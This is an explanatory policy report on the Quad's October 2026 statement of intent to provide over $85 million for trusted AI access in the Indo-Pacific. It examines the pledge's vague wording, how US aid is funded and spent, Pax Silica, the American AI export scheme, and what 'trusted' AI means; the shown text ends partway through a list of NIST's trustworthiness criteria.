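# The Quad's $85 Million Pledge for Trusted AI Access in the Indo-Pacific (October 2026)

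## The Quad and its meeting in Atlanta

The Quad, short for Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, is an informal grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. The four governments use it to coordinate their policies in the Indo-Pacific, especially in South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Pacific islands. On 31 October 2026, their foreign ministers met in Atlanta and issued a joint press release on economic prosperity and security. They said they intended to provide over $85 million to support access to "trusted" artificial intelligence (AI) in the region, and outlined plans for minerals, computer chips, telecom networks and shipping.

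The Quad is not an alliance, because its members have not promised through it to defend one another. The United States has separate defence treaties with Japan and with Australia, but India stays out of military alliances, so a looser format suits it. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, call the Quad "semi-formal", which seems about right, since its leaders hold summits but it has no headquarters.

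### From tsunami relief to summits

The four countries first acted as a group after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed about 228,000 people in 14 countries. According to a timeline by the Indian think tank ORF, they formed a coalition to coordinate and speed up aid. The coalition disbanded within weeks and left the work to the United Nations.

Shinzo Abe, who became prime minister of Japan in 2006, wanted something more lasting. Senior officials of the four countries first met in 2007, and in August of that year Abe spoke to India's parliament of a "confluence of the two seas", meaning that the Pacific and Indian Oceans now formed a single strategic space. The usual founding date is therefore 2007, as in the Atlantic Council's *Bolstering cooperation among Quad and Pacific Island countries*.

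The Quad lapsed almost at once. China protested to all four governments, Abe resigned in September 2007, and early in 2008 a new Australian government made clear it did not want a second round. The four countries did not meet in this format again for most of a decade.

Officials revived the Quad in November 2017. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, predicted that it would "dissipate like sea foam", according to the United States Studies Centre's *How the Quad can deliver in a new strategic era*. But foreign ministers began to meet in 2019, and the leaders first met by video in March 2021 and in person that September, when they called themselves "the Quad" in the Biden administration's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021). They held their fourth in-person summit in Wilmington, Delaware, in September 2024.

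India had hoped to host the next leaders' summit in 2025, but strains with the United States, partly over tariffs, delayed it, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In November 2025 an unnamed Australian analyst quoted by the United States Studies Centre judged the Quad "either dead or on life support". The foreign ministers kept the group active in 2026. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said on a visit to India in May that Washington wanted the Quad to take more concrete action. The four leaders did not meet again until 17 November 2026, in Manila, two and a half weeks after the ministers' meeting in Atlanta.

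### Working without a treaty or a budget

The Quad has no founding treaty, no secretariat and no common fund. Leaders and ministers give direction when they meet, and senior officials, whom diplomats call sherpas, do the work between meetings.

The sherpas met before the Atlanta meeting in New Delhi on 3 September 2026, hosted by India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri. Australia sent a deputy secretary of its foreign ministry, Japan a senior deputy minister, and the United States its ambassador to India, Sergio Gor, who is also its special envoy to the region. According to their press release, which Japan's foreign ministry published in translation as *日米豪印シェルパ会合プレスリリース（仮訳）* (2026), they reviewed the progress of current projects and prepared for the next meeting of their ministers. They grouped the projects under four headings: security at sea and across borders, the economy, new technologies,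 and disaster relief.

Below the sherpas, ministries and agencies deal with one another directly. In July 2024 remarks redistributed by Publicnow (2024), India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said that ministers' meetings help set direction, but that it was more important that a growing number of government agencies, and stakeholders outside government, now regularly work together on Quad business.

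Money and equipment come from whichever government volunteers them. India, for example, runs the disaster relief exercise that the Quad planned for November 2026, and the other three send observers. A "Quad project" is therefore usually one or more national projects under a shared label. This makes projects quick to start, because four finance ministries don't have to negotiate a budget, but also easy to drop. It also means that outsiders can't look up the Quad's total spending in a single set of accounts.

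### Forty minutes beside the G20

The Atlanta meeting began shortly after nine on a Saturday morning and lasted about 40 minutes, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *日米豪印外相、アトランタで今年3回目の会合 AI支援に8500万ドル超の意向* (2026). Rubio hosted Jaishankar, Toshimitsu Motegi of Japan and Penny Wong of Australia. All four were in the city for a meeting of foreign ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies, and they held the Quad talks shortly before the final G20 session.

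It was their third meeting of the year. They had met for about an hour in New Delhi on 26 May, when they launched an energy security initiative and a framework for cooperation on critical minerals, and for another hour in Manila on 22 July. The Manila and Atlanta meetings both took place on the sidelines of other conferences.

The conference in Manila was ASEAN's. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, founded in 1967, has eleven member states, from Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, to Brunei, with fewer than half a million. Unlike the Quad, it has a charter and a permanent secretariat, in Jakarta. Its members decide by consensus, and they include close partners of China as well as the Philippines, a United States treaty ally in open dispute with China at sea. ASEAN governments have long insisted on "centrality", the principle that regional diplomacy should run through meetings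 that ASEAN convenes. A club of four outside powers with plans for Southeast Asia is in tension with that principle, so the Quad ministers make a point of deferring to it. In the *Joint Press Release on Cooperation with ASEAN by the Quad Foreign Ministers* (2026), issued in Manila, they declared their "unwavering support for ASEAN unity and centrality". Several of the plans they announced in Atlanta depend on ASEAN countries wanting to take part.

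The conversation in Atlanta ranged over the East and South China Seas and the Middle East. Motegi also raised North Korea's nuclear weapons, its past abductions of Japanese citizens, and malicious cyber activity. He called the meeting "a meaningful opportunity to demonstrate the outcomes of practical cooperation", as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *Quad ministers tout progress on supply chains, critical minerals in Atlanta* (2026), and the joint press release reads accordingly, as a long inventory of projects. In brief, the ministers

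- called economic security a pillar of international stability, and expressed grave concern about economic coercion (the use of trade or investment measures, or the threat of them, to make another country change its policy), including "arbitrary export restrictions";
- stressed the need for free navigation through the Strait of Hormuz, the Red Sea and the Bab el-Mandeb strait;
- stated their intent to fund access to AI, partly through a scheme named the Quad SI Accelerator;
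- reported on joint work to recover critical minerals from scrap and discarded electronics, towards which the United States is to give $10 million for facilities in India and ASEAN countries;
- announced a search for weak points in the supply chains for advanced chips and AI equipment, and said they would pick priority countries for cooperation on trusted telecom networks;
- listed work on ports in Fiji, undersea cables and fuel reserves, a new forum for business leaders, and a meeting of their export credit agencies (public bodies that lend to exporters or insure them) in Tokyo on 18 November;
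- described a voyage from Chennai to Perth on which officials of all four countries sailed aboard an Indian coast guard ship, and set the first exercise of a maritime surveillance scheme for 2027;
- condemned the criminal groups behind online scam centres, and offered condolences for the floods in Nepal in August.

Officials had presumably settled the text beforehand, since forty minutes is too short to negotiate it. The ministers did not name the country responsible for the coercion. In the Reuters report *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions*, Andrea Shalal (2026) noted that they "stopped short of calling out China", although Japan had been extremely critical of China's limits on critical mineral exports. At the end of the text, the ministers looked forward to a leaders' summit but gave no date or place.

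### What the press release commits anyone to

It is not legally binding, though its title alone does not settle that. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. In the Aegean Sea case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1978, Greece argued that Turkey had agreed to let the court rule on their seabed dispute through a joint communiqué, which the two countries' prime ministers had released to the press after talks in Brussels. The judges accepted that a joint communiqué could be a binding agreement, but concluded from the terms of this one and the circumstances in which it was drawn up that it was not.

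The Atlanta text fails the same test more plainly. The copy at Targeted News Service shows that the US State Department's spokesperson's office issued it as a "Media Note", under a line that presents it as a statement "released by" the four ministers. Ministers who mean to bind their countries sign a document and usually say when it takes effect. The wording on AI also suggests that the text isn't binding, since it states an intent to provide money, which is less than a promise. No parliament had to approve the text, no court can enforce it, and a government that changes its mind breaks no law. Each government still has to fund its share from its own budget, under its own rules.

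Such texts have some force. Officials negotiate them line by line, and the sherpas review the list of projects before the next meeting, so a government that neglects a project has to explain itself to three partners. Two items in the Atlanta text, the recovery of minerals and a forum on fuel security held in September, grew out of frameworks ministers had announced in New Delhi five months earlier, which suggests that the follow-up works at least some of the time. But the items differ a good deal in how firm they are. The coast guard voyage had already happened and the export credit agencies had a date and a city, while the $85 million, the figure most likely to make headlines, rested on a statement of intent.

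### "Super Intelligence"

The "SI" in Quad SI Accelerator stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for all artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changed the term but not the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). In official American usage, "Super Intelligence" now includes translation apps and programs that spot crop disease in photographs.

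The new name quickly entered diplomacy. Within a week, the United States and 16 other countries had endorsed an initiative to use "Super Intelligence" to speed up scientific discovery and widen researchers' access to advanced computing, IANS reported in *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Apart from the name, these are ordinary aims of AI policy.

In Atlanta, the other three governments accepted the American term "Super Intelligence (SI)" in the authoritative English text, but added a footnote that "SI" refers to AI in Australia, India and Japan. The Japanese foreign ministry's provisional translation puts "AI" first and the American term after it in brackets, as 日本時事新聞 pointed out. This caution is understandable because the literal Japanese translation, 超知能, is also the standard word for a machine more intelligent than people.

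"Superintelligence" already had this meaning in English long before the order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word familiar, used it for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. Researchers and AI companies still use it that way when they argue about whether anyone should build superintelligence and how soon someone might. The Atlanta pledge is about helping other countries get and use the kind of AI already on sale, and has nothing to do with that argument.

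On 20 November, after the Manila summit, Trump said the accelerator was "aligning our four countries to develop superintelligence", according to IANS in *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026). If Trump was using the word as his administration does, he meant AI in general. In Bostrom's sense, the remark would mean that the four governments had started a joint project to build a machine cleverer than any human. Even in the administration's sense, "develop" goes further than the ministers did in Atlanta, where they spoke of technical and financial support for access. Trump did not say how the four countries would divide such work or what research the United States would share, so the remark alone is weak evidence that the scheme's purpose had changed.

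## The $85 million pledge and the Quad SI Accelerator

In a single sentence, the ministers stated their intent to provide over $85 million in technical and financial assistance to support access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific, including through the Quad SI Accelerator. Almost every phrase of the pledge gives the four governments some flexibility.

### The wording

The ministers stated only an "intent to provide" the $85 million, which is weak language for a funding pledge. *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) reports that they were firmer about the $10 million for recovering minerals, which they welcomed as a US "commitment". The minerals money has a named donor and named destinations, but the ministers named neither for the AI money, which is more than eight times as much.

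The pledge of "over $85 million" sets a minimum but no period for spending it. The money would make a modest aid programme if spent in one year, but over five years it would come to about $17 million a year from the four governments combined. Governments that set a target tend to pick a round number, such as 50 or 100 million, so perhaps officials asked each government what it could count and added up the answers.

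If so, some of the money may not be new. A donor can meet its share by asking parliament for more, by taking money from other aid projects, or by counting AI projects it would have paid for anyway. Only extra money from parliament increases total aid. The ministers did not say where their money would come from.

"Technical assistance" means people and know-how, such as advisers in a ministry, a course for engineers or help with drafting a data protection law. Donors often buy it from consultants and universities at home, so little of the money may reach the recipient country. "Financial assistance" includes grants, but it can also include loans and loan guarantees. A $10 million grant costs the donor the full amount, but a loan of that size costs very little if the borrower repays it at close to the market rate of interest, and a guarantee requires no cash unless the borrower defaults. Governments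 that counted loans and guarantees at face value could therefore reach $85 million at a much lower cost to their taxpayers.

"Support access" is even vaguer. Access could mean time on AI chips, subscriptions to a commercial model, a local data centre, a faster internet connection, or staff who know how to use any of these. It could be for governments, universities, companies or the public. Under this wording, paying for a study of a data centre counts as supporting access even if nobody builds the centre. The ministers did not define "trusted" either, though the word presumably affects which suppliers can benefit.

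The phrase "including through the Quad SI Accelerator" means that some of the $85 million may go through other channels, so the sum is not the Accelerator's budget. The Atlanta plan sets no separate budget for the scheme, as EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026) pointed out. In business, an accelerator is a programme of a few months that gives young companies money, advice and contacts. The ministers may have had something like that in mind, or they may have chosen the word only for its appeal.

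### What the ministers left out

Jha noted on the day of the meeting that the ministers had not said how much each country would contribute or how the assistance would be distributed. After the leaders' summit in Manila, EconoTimes reported that the plan had no country allocations, project list or delivery schedule.

The countries' undisclosed shares matter because they determine how much the pledge depends on any one donor. If the four countries split the sum equally, each would owe about $21 million, and losing one donor would leave three quarters of the money in place. If the United States is paying for nearly all of it, the pledge depends on the US Congress and on one administration's priorities. India is a donor but could also receive some of the money. It is a large developing country in the Indo-Pacific, and the ministers did not rule out spending part of the pledge there, as the United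 States will do with its $10 million for minerals.

Quad governments have been more specific about smaller sums. In a fact sheet from their 2024 summit, published on the Indian prime minister's website, they said they were working to provide over $4 million in humanitarian aid to Vietnam after Typhoon Yagi. The Indian news agency ANI reported that the United States and Japan had pledged $8 million that year for field trials and a training academy in the Philippines for Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks with equipment from different manufacturers. Anyone could later ask officials in Hanoi or Manila whether the help had arrived, but there is no obvious person to ask about the AI pledge.

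### What the leaders added in Manila

On 17 November the leaders devoted two sentences to the Accelerator in their *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), which Australia's prime minister published. They affirmed its importance and said it "is intended to coordinate and fund" efforts to support access to trusted AI, its deployment, and technical assistance across the region.

"Deployment" goes a little further than the ministers' "access", because it means putting a system to work, for example in a hospital or a tax office. The difference between coordinating and funding matters more, because funding requires a budget, someone to choose projects, and rules on who answers for the money, while coordinating only requires officials to tell one another what they are doing. The leaders named no office, director or application procedure. As the Quad has no common fund, each government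 will most likely pay for its own projects, and officials will compare lists under the name "Accelerator". That could still be useful if it stops two donors from paying for the same training course.

The leaders set no date for the Accelerator to begin work, though they did for some other plans, such as early 2027 for the business forum. They did not repeat the $85 million figure in their joint text.

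Trump mentioned the figure at the summit, but how he described it is uncertain. EconoTimes reported that he "cited a funding commitment". Open Magazine reported in *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026) that he announced more than $85 million "in funding", while ChinaTechNews.com wrote in *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026) that the group is "spending" it. All three are paraphrases. IANS quotes long passages of his speech in *Quad's revival, cooperation and friendship grown much deeper* (2026), but not the sentence with the figure, so the word "commitment" may be a journalist's. Reporters had already strengthened the language after Atlanta, when the Japanese news agency Jiji wrote of "a plan to provide" the money under the headline *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026).

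Even if Trump did say "commitment", he would only have made it more embarrassing not to pay, because he could not commit the other three governments or make Congress approve money it had not yet approved.

He was clearer about the purpose. ChinaTechNews.com quoted him as wanting the technology's future to be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests". That goal concerns who supplies AI, and it could conflict with widening access. Officials who want to win markets from Chinese suppliers will spend where those suppliers are bidding for contracts, which is often not where they would spend to help people without AI.

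### The $50 million for Malaysia

After the summit, the United States made Malaysia an offer that looks a lot like the Atlanta pledge. On 18 November, Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, announced that the United States would help develop Malaysia's sovereign AI cloud, an AI computing service meant to stay under national control. The United States indicated that it intends to provide $50 million in financing, along with technical assistance and training, the Malaysian communications regulator said in Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). American technology companies are to take part. The two governments also said they "intend to deepen cooperation" on AI and secure digital technologies, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026).

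Like the $85 million pledge, the $50 million offer to Malaysia states an intention and a sum and combines money with advice, but it also names a recipient and a project. It is unclear whether the $50 million counts towards the $85 million. If it does, Malaysia, a fairly prosperous country, will receive almost 60 percent of the minimum sum, leaving about $35 million for the rest of the Indo-Pacific. If it doesn't, the United States has offered Malaysia alone more than half as much as the four governments offered the whole region.

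It is also unclear whether the money is a grant or a loan, since "financing" can mean either. Either way, it is much less than the 2 billion ringgit the Malaysian government is investing in the project, according to the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). At about four ringgit to the dollar, that is some $500 million, or ten times the American offer.

The offer was part of a larger sales drive. AsiaOne's *Trump unveils $22b of Southeast Asia deals for US firms* (2026) reports that the White House presented US support for AI programmes in Malaysia and Brunei alongside more than $17 billion in deals and investments for American companies, including a sale of 20 Boeing aircraft. A network company in Brunei plans to award a data centre contract to the American firm Vertiv, with nearly $1 billion of the spending going to US vendors. Stan's *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (2026) reports that the White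 House also said its "SI Exports Program" would supply American AI clouds to the Philippines and Malaysia. Helping someone buy AI is one way for a government to support access to it, and the Atlanta wording is broad enough to cover public money used to facilitate such sales.

### From a stated intent to a payment

Each of the four governments has its own process for turning a pledge into a payment. The American financial year begins in October, the Australian in July, and the Indian and Japanese in April. The United States is a good example because so much of its process is written down.

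Under the US Constitution, money can be drawn from the Treasury only if Congress has appropriated it by law, so a secretary of state can announce planned spending but cannot fund it alone. Most foreign aid comes from annual acts that divide the money into accounts and attach conditions. Agencies then have a limited time to commit it, often two years. Rubio's share of the $85 million could come from money Congress had already approved or from money the administration had yet to request. The pledge is much less certain if the administration still has to request the money.

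The agency then chooses projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this works for projects that counter Chinese influence, to which Congress has directed at least $1.6 billion since the 2020 financial year. According to GAO's *Countering China* (2026), a working group drawn from several agencies drafts guidance each year, and embassies and departmental bureaus submit proposals under set themes, such as economic coercion. The embassies and bureaus did not have to consult regional or subject specialists about their proposals. GAO also recommended issuing the guidance earlier, so that officials have more time to prepare proposals and then commit the money. The AI assistance may come from a different fund, but it will need a similar way to turn a theme into projects.

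Next, the agency notifies Congress, which it usually has to do at least 15 days before it commits foreign aid. By custom, senior members of the relevant committees can hold up a project while they ask questions. *US looks to boost anti-China spending worldwide by hundreds of millions* (Lee, 2026) described a July 2026 notice, obtained by the Associated Press, in which the administration told Congress that it intended to spend $175.8 million on replacing old undersea cables in the Caribbean and Central America. The administration listed five countries that should benefit and said the money would pay for installing cables and helping governments work with private cable companies. This too was only a statement of intent, but it named a single donor, a type of equipment and specific places. A similar notice for AI projects in the Indo-Pacific would be much better evidence of progress than another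 joint statement.

The agency awards a grant, contract or loan only after that. American officials call this an obligation because the government then owes the recipient money. The government usually pays as the work gets done, sometimes over several years.

The process can break down at any stage. In January 2025 an executive order paused new foreign aid obligations. The cuts that followed dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, and hit projects that had already been approved, including some meant to counter China. Lee reported that in May 2026 the administration told Congress it had spent several hundred million dollars of counter-China money from the 2024 budget, while many other projects funded for 2024 and 2025 were on hold. Even the money that was spent had taken up to two years to go out. At that pace, AI assistance from a 2027 budget might reach its projects in 2029. By July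 the administration was planning to revive some of the work it had stopped, so interrupted projects may resume, but a training academy or a small technology company may not survive a two-year gap.

It is also hard to tell afterwards where the money went. The State Department and USAID reported about 470 counter-China projects from the 2020 to 2023 budgets, worth nearly $1.2 billion. Officials could not give GAO the dates of 129 of them, and they had no data on the projects that resulted from almost a third of the approved proposals. They had not assessed the results of the programme as a whole. The State Department agreed with GAO's recommendations, which include keeping complete records. That programme belonged to one country, whereas the Quad's $85 million is spread across four governments, so outsiders will probably need a published list of projects, with amounts, to check whether the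 Quad has kept its pledge.

### What $85 million would buy

About 700 million people live in Southeast Asia. If the four governments spent all $85 million there, it would come to about 12 US cents per person. The Indo-Pacific also includes South Asia and the Pacific islands, so the average for the full region would be much lower.

Computing time is a better measure of access to AI. Researchers and companies that don't own AI chips can rent them by the hour. Prices depend on the chip, the supplier and the length of the contract, but take $3 an hour for one high-end chip as an illustration. Then $85 million ÷ $3 gives 28.3 million chip-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the money would keep about 3,230 chips running day and night for one year. Shared out among 700 million people, that is less than two and a half minutes each. A higher or lower price changes the result in proportion:

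| Assumed price per chip-hour | Chip-hours | Chips running for one year | Time per Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 42.5 million | about 4,850 | 3.6 minutes |
| $3 | 28.3 million | about 3,230 | 2.4 minutes |
| $6 | 14.2 million | about 1,620 | 1.2 minutes |

A few thousand chips would be enough for a respectable shared facility for a country's universities, but too few to compete with the leading AI companies, which train their models on clusters of more than 100,000. If the $85 million were spent on ordinary $20-a-month subscriptions instead, it would cover about 354,000 people for a year, or roughly one in 2,000 Southeast Asians.

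Amazon, which owns the largest cloud business, plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). At about $25 million an hour, Amazon spends $85 million in under three and a half hours. The comparison is imperfect because some of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses and delivery, and because companies, unlike aid donors, expect to earn back what they spend on data centres. But the gap is wide enough to show that the Quad could not build much of the region's AI infrastructure with $85 million.

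### Whether a small sum can matter

The $85 million pledge can make a difference if it pays for things that cost far less than chips and that companies don't supply on their own. Training is the simplest example. If a course costs $1,000 a person, $85 million would train 85,000 people. In a small country, a few dozen of them could staff the offices that buy AI systems for the government and check whether they work. The Quad countries have planned training on a modest scale before. In 2024 the United States said it would invest over $7 million to expand the Open RAN academy beyond the Philippines, including courses in South Asia, ANI reported. The AI pledge is more than five times that sum and the original $8 million combined.

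People who have learned to use AI still need computers, data and permission to use them at work, and the best may leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Donors can easily report how many people finished a course, but finding out what they did next is much harder. GAO found this kind of follow-up missing from the American programme.

Preparing projects is another good use for a small budget. Before a bank will lend for a data centre, somebody has to study the demand, the power supply and the land, and draft the contracts. Poorer governments often lack the specialists to do this, so outside help could make a difference. If the work costs 5 percent of a project's value, $85 million could pay to prepare projects worth $1.7 billion, though somebody else would still have to pay for the projects themselves. A careful study will also sometimes show that a project shouldn't be built, which can save a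 country a lot of money but doesn't expand access.

The most ambitious hope is that public money will draw in private money. A government can encourage companies to invest more by taking the riskiest part of an investment or guaranteeing a loan. *Blended finance in the poorest countries* (2019), by Samantha Attridge and Lars Engen of the think tank ODI, estimated that each dollar invested by development banks and similar institutions had drawn in only about 75 cents of private money on average, and 37 cents in low-income countries. At 75 cents, $85 million would draw in another $64 million, for a total of about $149 million. These estimates cover investment of every kind and predate the AI boom. AI projects may do better, since technology companies are keener to build data centres now than they were in 2019.

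That keenness makes the claim harder to test. Morningstar noted that Malaysia was already attracting billions of dollars of investment from global technology companies before the United States offered its $50 million. If American companies now invest in the sovereign cloud, officials could credit the public money with a large amount of private investment, much of which might have come anyway. In the Pacific islands, where customers are few and far apart, a small grant is more likely to pay for something that would not otherwise exist, but it will attract few investors. Officials who want to report a large private contribution therefore have a reason to spend in places like Malaysia, even though the same money would probably add more access in places like Tonga.

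## Pax Silica and the meaning of trusted AI

The ministers did not define "trusted" AI in Atlanta. Jha reports that they stressed that AI, and initiatives such as Pax Silica, are important to future economic growth. Pax Silica, which often uses the word "trusted", is a US-led group of countries that cooperates on the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. All four Quad countries belong to it.

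### What Pax Silica's members have agreed

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound manufacturers use to produce silicon for chips. Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Israel and the United States signed the founding text that day, according to Australia's Department of Industry in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). India was not in the first group, according to NE Global in *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. It joined in February 2026.

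The *Pax Silica Declaration* is only about 500 words long and uses soft verbs such as affirm, recognise, encourage and believe. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate how they screen foreign investment, respond to dumping and overcapacity, and keep outsiders from gaining control of sensitive technology. They also want to build cables and data centres. The closest they come to a promise is on the full range of AI technology, to which they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The text contains no budget, deadlines or procedure for dealing with a member that ignores it.

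Membership is harder to pin down than it should be, because the group has produced three declarations with different sets of supporters:

| Text | Date | Governments behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | 12 December 2025 | Seven at the launch; more than 20 by June 2026, including Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity | 25 June 2026 | Apparently 36, including the United States and India |
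| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | The seven from the launch, plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates |

The June total of more than 20 comes from *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. Free Press Journal's *Pax Silica Summit* (2026) reports that India, the United States and 34 others endorsed what seems to be the Declaration on AI Opportunity. The ten signatories in the last row, listed in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), are the best guide to the inner circle because they signed at what the organisers called a "Founders Retreat". Singapore is the only ASEAN member among them, and none is a Pacific island state. Most of the countries the Quad wants to help were therefore absent when this group agreed its latest plans.

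In San Francisco, the ten governments agreed to work together to protect critical technology supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Like the Quad ministers, they complained of economic coercion without naming China.

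### Projects and funds

Pax Silica has so far produced more announcements than action, although Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs it, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" at its June summit (Prokerala, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). The largest announcement was the Pax Silica Fund. On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to critical minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. The amount is almost three times the Quad's AI pledge, but like that pledge it was a statement of intent. Bureaucracy Times, in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent.

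The most developed project concerns shipping. In June, Helberg announced a platform called Pax Pass, to operate first through Panama, and in August the State Department invited bids to build an AI-enabled cargo-checking system there. The system would use customs declarations, shipping records and other data to estimate the risk of each shipment, so that qualifying cargo could clear customs faster. The department proposed to spend up to $50 million, though the competition's public listing showed estimated total funding of $0. Applicants had eight days, from 12 to 20 August. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, had not been able to confirm a winner or a start of operations, but it noted that a failed search of the records does not prove that no award exists.

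Other plans include a training programme with Stanford University, called the Foundry School, and an industrial hub in the Philippines. Focal News' *US and Nine Allies Sign AI Supply-Chain Pact in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the hub would cover the area of 3,000 football fields and that tens of thousands of Filipinos had protested against it. Focal News is a local San Francisco site, so the crowd figure needs better support. Still, opposition near that scale would be a warning to the Quad, whose projects also need local consent.

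ORF America's sympathetic paper *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* judged the group's aims consistent with the interests of both American parties but found no clear, practical partnerships between governments and companies. It urged members to announce specific investments, mineral purchase agreements or construction projects by the group's first anniversary in December 2026. The Senate's appropriations committee has also called on the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica, in a statement that accompanies its 2027 spending bill but is not itself law.

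### Whether Pax Silica has absorbed the Quad's technology work

Dhruva Jaishankar, the executive director of ORF America and the Indian foreign minister's son, wrote after the ministers' May meeting that Pax Silica "appears to have subsumed" cooperation on technology among small groups of countries such as the Quad. His *Five Takeaways from the Quad Joint Statement* (2026) called critical and emerging technologies the one "comparatively underwhelming" area of the Quad's agenda. He attributed this to differing priorities: the United States treats technology as a competition and wants little regulation, India cares more about putting it to use, Japan about its own industry, and Australia about niches such as quantum computing. He added that pairs of countries often prefer to deal with each other directly.

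The *Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting Joint Statement* (2026) from that meeting supports him. In it, the ministers welcomed Pax Silica "as a pillar of our shared economic security agenda". They planned more modest technology work for the Quad itself: next-generation communications standards, a workshop on digital identity, and a dialogue on training people who write standards.

Pax Silica's membership also supports his argument. South Korea makes most of the world's advanced memory chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced processors. South Korea and the Netherlands are in Pax Silica but not in the Quad, so the four Quad governments have good reason to use the larger group to secure the supply of chips.

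In Atlanta, five months after Dhruva Jaishankar wrote, the ministers gave the Quad its own AI scheme, along with a search for weak points in chip supply and a plan for telecom networks. The San Francisco signatories have since proposed working groups on AI adoption and on supply chains, which cover much of the same ground. This blurs what could have been a sensible division of labour, with Pax Silica organising supply among producers and the Quad helping poorer countries become users. The leaders did not resolve the overlap in Manila. All four of their governments had endorsed the San Francisco Declaration two days earlier, yet the summit text published by the Prime Minister of Australia does not mention Pax Silica. The "absorption" thesis probably still holds for chips and minerals, but is weaker for AI assistance, where the Accelerator at least gives the Quad a separate label.

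### The American AI Exports Program

The United States also has a national scheme for spreading its AI. In July 2025 Trump created the American AI Exports Program with an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. A "stack" is the set of layers that a working AI service needs. Under the order, the Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose packages that combine

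- chips, servers, cloud services and networking;
- systems for collecting and labelling data;
- AI models;
- measures to protect the models and systems from attack;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or education.

Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and the government help it would like. The packages officials choose become eligible for existing support, such as federal loans and guarantees, political risk insurance, and funding for feasibility studies. A health ministry that lacks the staff to assemble a system from parts could buy one ready-made, and the American suppliers would gain a customer that may find it expensive to switch.

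The programme started slowly. In October 2025 the Commerce Department was still asking companies how it should work. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, US officials added a scheme to bring partner countries' own companies into the packages, and a "Tech Corps" of Peace Corps volunteers to help put AI to use. By November the White House, now calling it the SI Exports Program, had named the Philippines and Malaysia as destinations for American AI clouds. The programme had named customers within sixteen months of the order that created it, which is further than the Quad SI Accelerator has got, though naming customers is still short of running a service for them.

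The two schemes could easily overlap. If the Accelerator pays for a government to study its AI needs and the study recommends an American package, Quad aid will have prepared an American sale. That would count as support for trusted AI as long as American suppliers count as trusted, and Washington comes close to defining "trusted" as American.

### Two meanings of "trusted"

When officials call AI "trusted", they usually mean that it comes from an approved company or country. In June 2026, for example, a senior American diplomat told a summit that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay in the hands of trusted partners, as Focus Taiwan reported in *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). This usage comes from telecoms. Since 2021, Indian operators have been allowed to connect new equipment only if a government authority has approved its source as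 "trusted". This approval determines who may supply the network and is separate from measuring how well a given router works.

A company can earn this kind of trust without changing how its AI behaves. American officials were worried about the links between G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Chinese firms, and wanted it to cut them. G42 promised to phase out Chinese hardware and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The United Arab Emirates is now in Pax Silica's inner circle.

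Engineers tend to use a related word, "trustworthy", for AI that tests have shown to work well and do little harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, published the best-known American account of it in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is

- valid and reliable, so that it does the job its users need and keeps doing it under the expected conditions;
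- safe, so that it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient, so that it withstands attacks and recovers from failures;
- accountable and transparent, so that people can find out how it works and who answers for it;
- explainable and interpretable, so that users can understand how it reached a result and what the result means;
- privacy-enhanced;
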